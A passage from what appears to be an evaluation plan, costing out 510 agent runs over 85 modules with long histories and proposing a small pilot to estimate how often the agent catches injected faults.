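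The basic plan would take 510 runs. Each of the 85 modules would be run six times, four times with a history and once in a fresh session for each of the two working repositories. Half of the 510 runs have a long history. If each of these long-history runs makes 40 calls to the model and sends 150,000 tokens per call, together they would use about 1.5 billion input tokens. At the $5 per million that SWE-Marathon lists for Claude Opus 4.8, those tokens would cost about $7,650 before any discount for repeated text. This excludes output tokens, the cost of producing the histories and any repeated runs.

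The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. A pilot with 10 or 15 modules would give a rough estimate of it and show whether the agent catches about 70% of the faults after a short history. If the agent catches nearly all of them, the faults are too easy to catch for the evaluation to show much of a decline.
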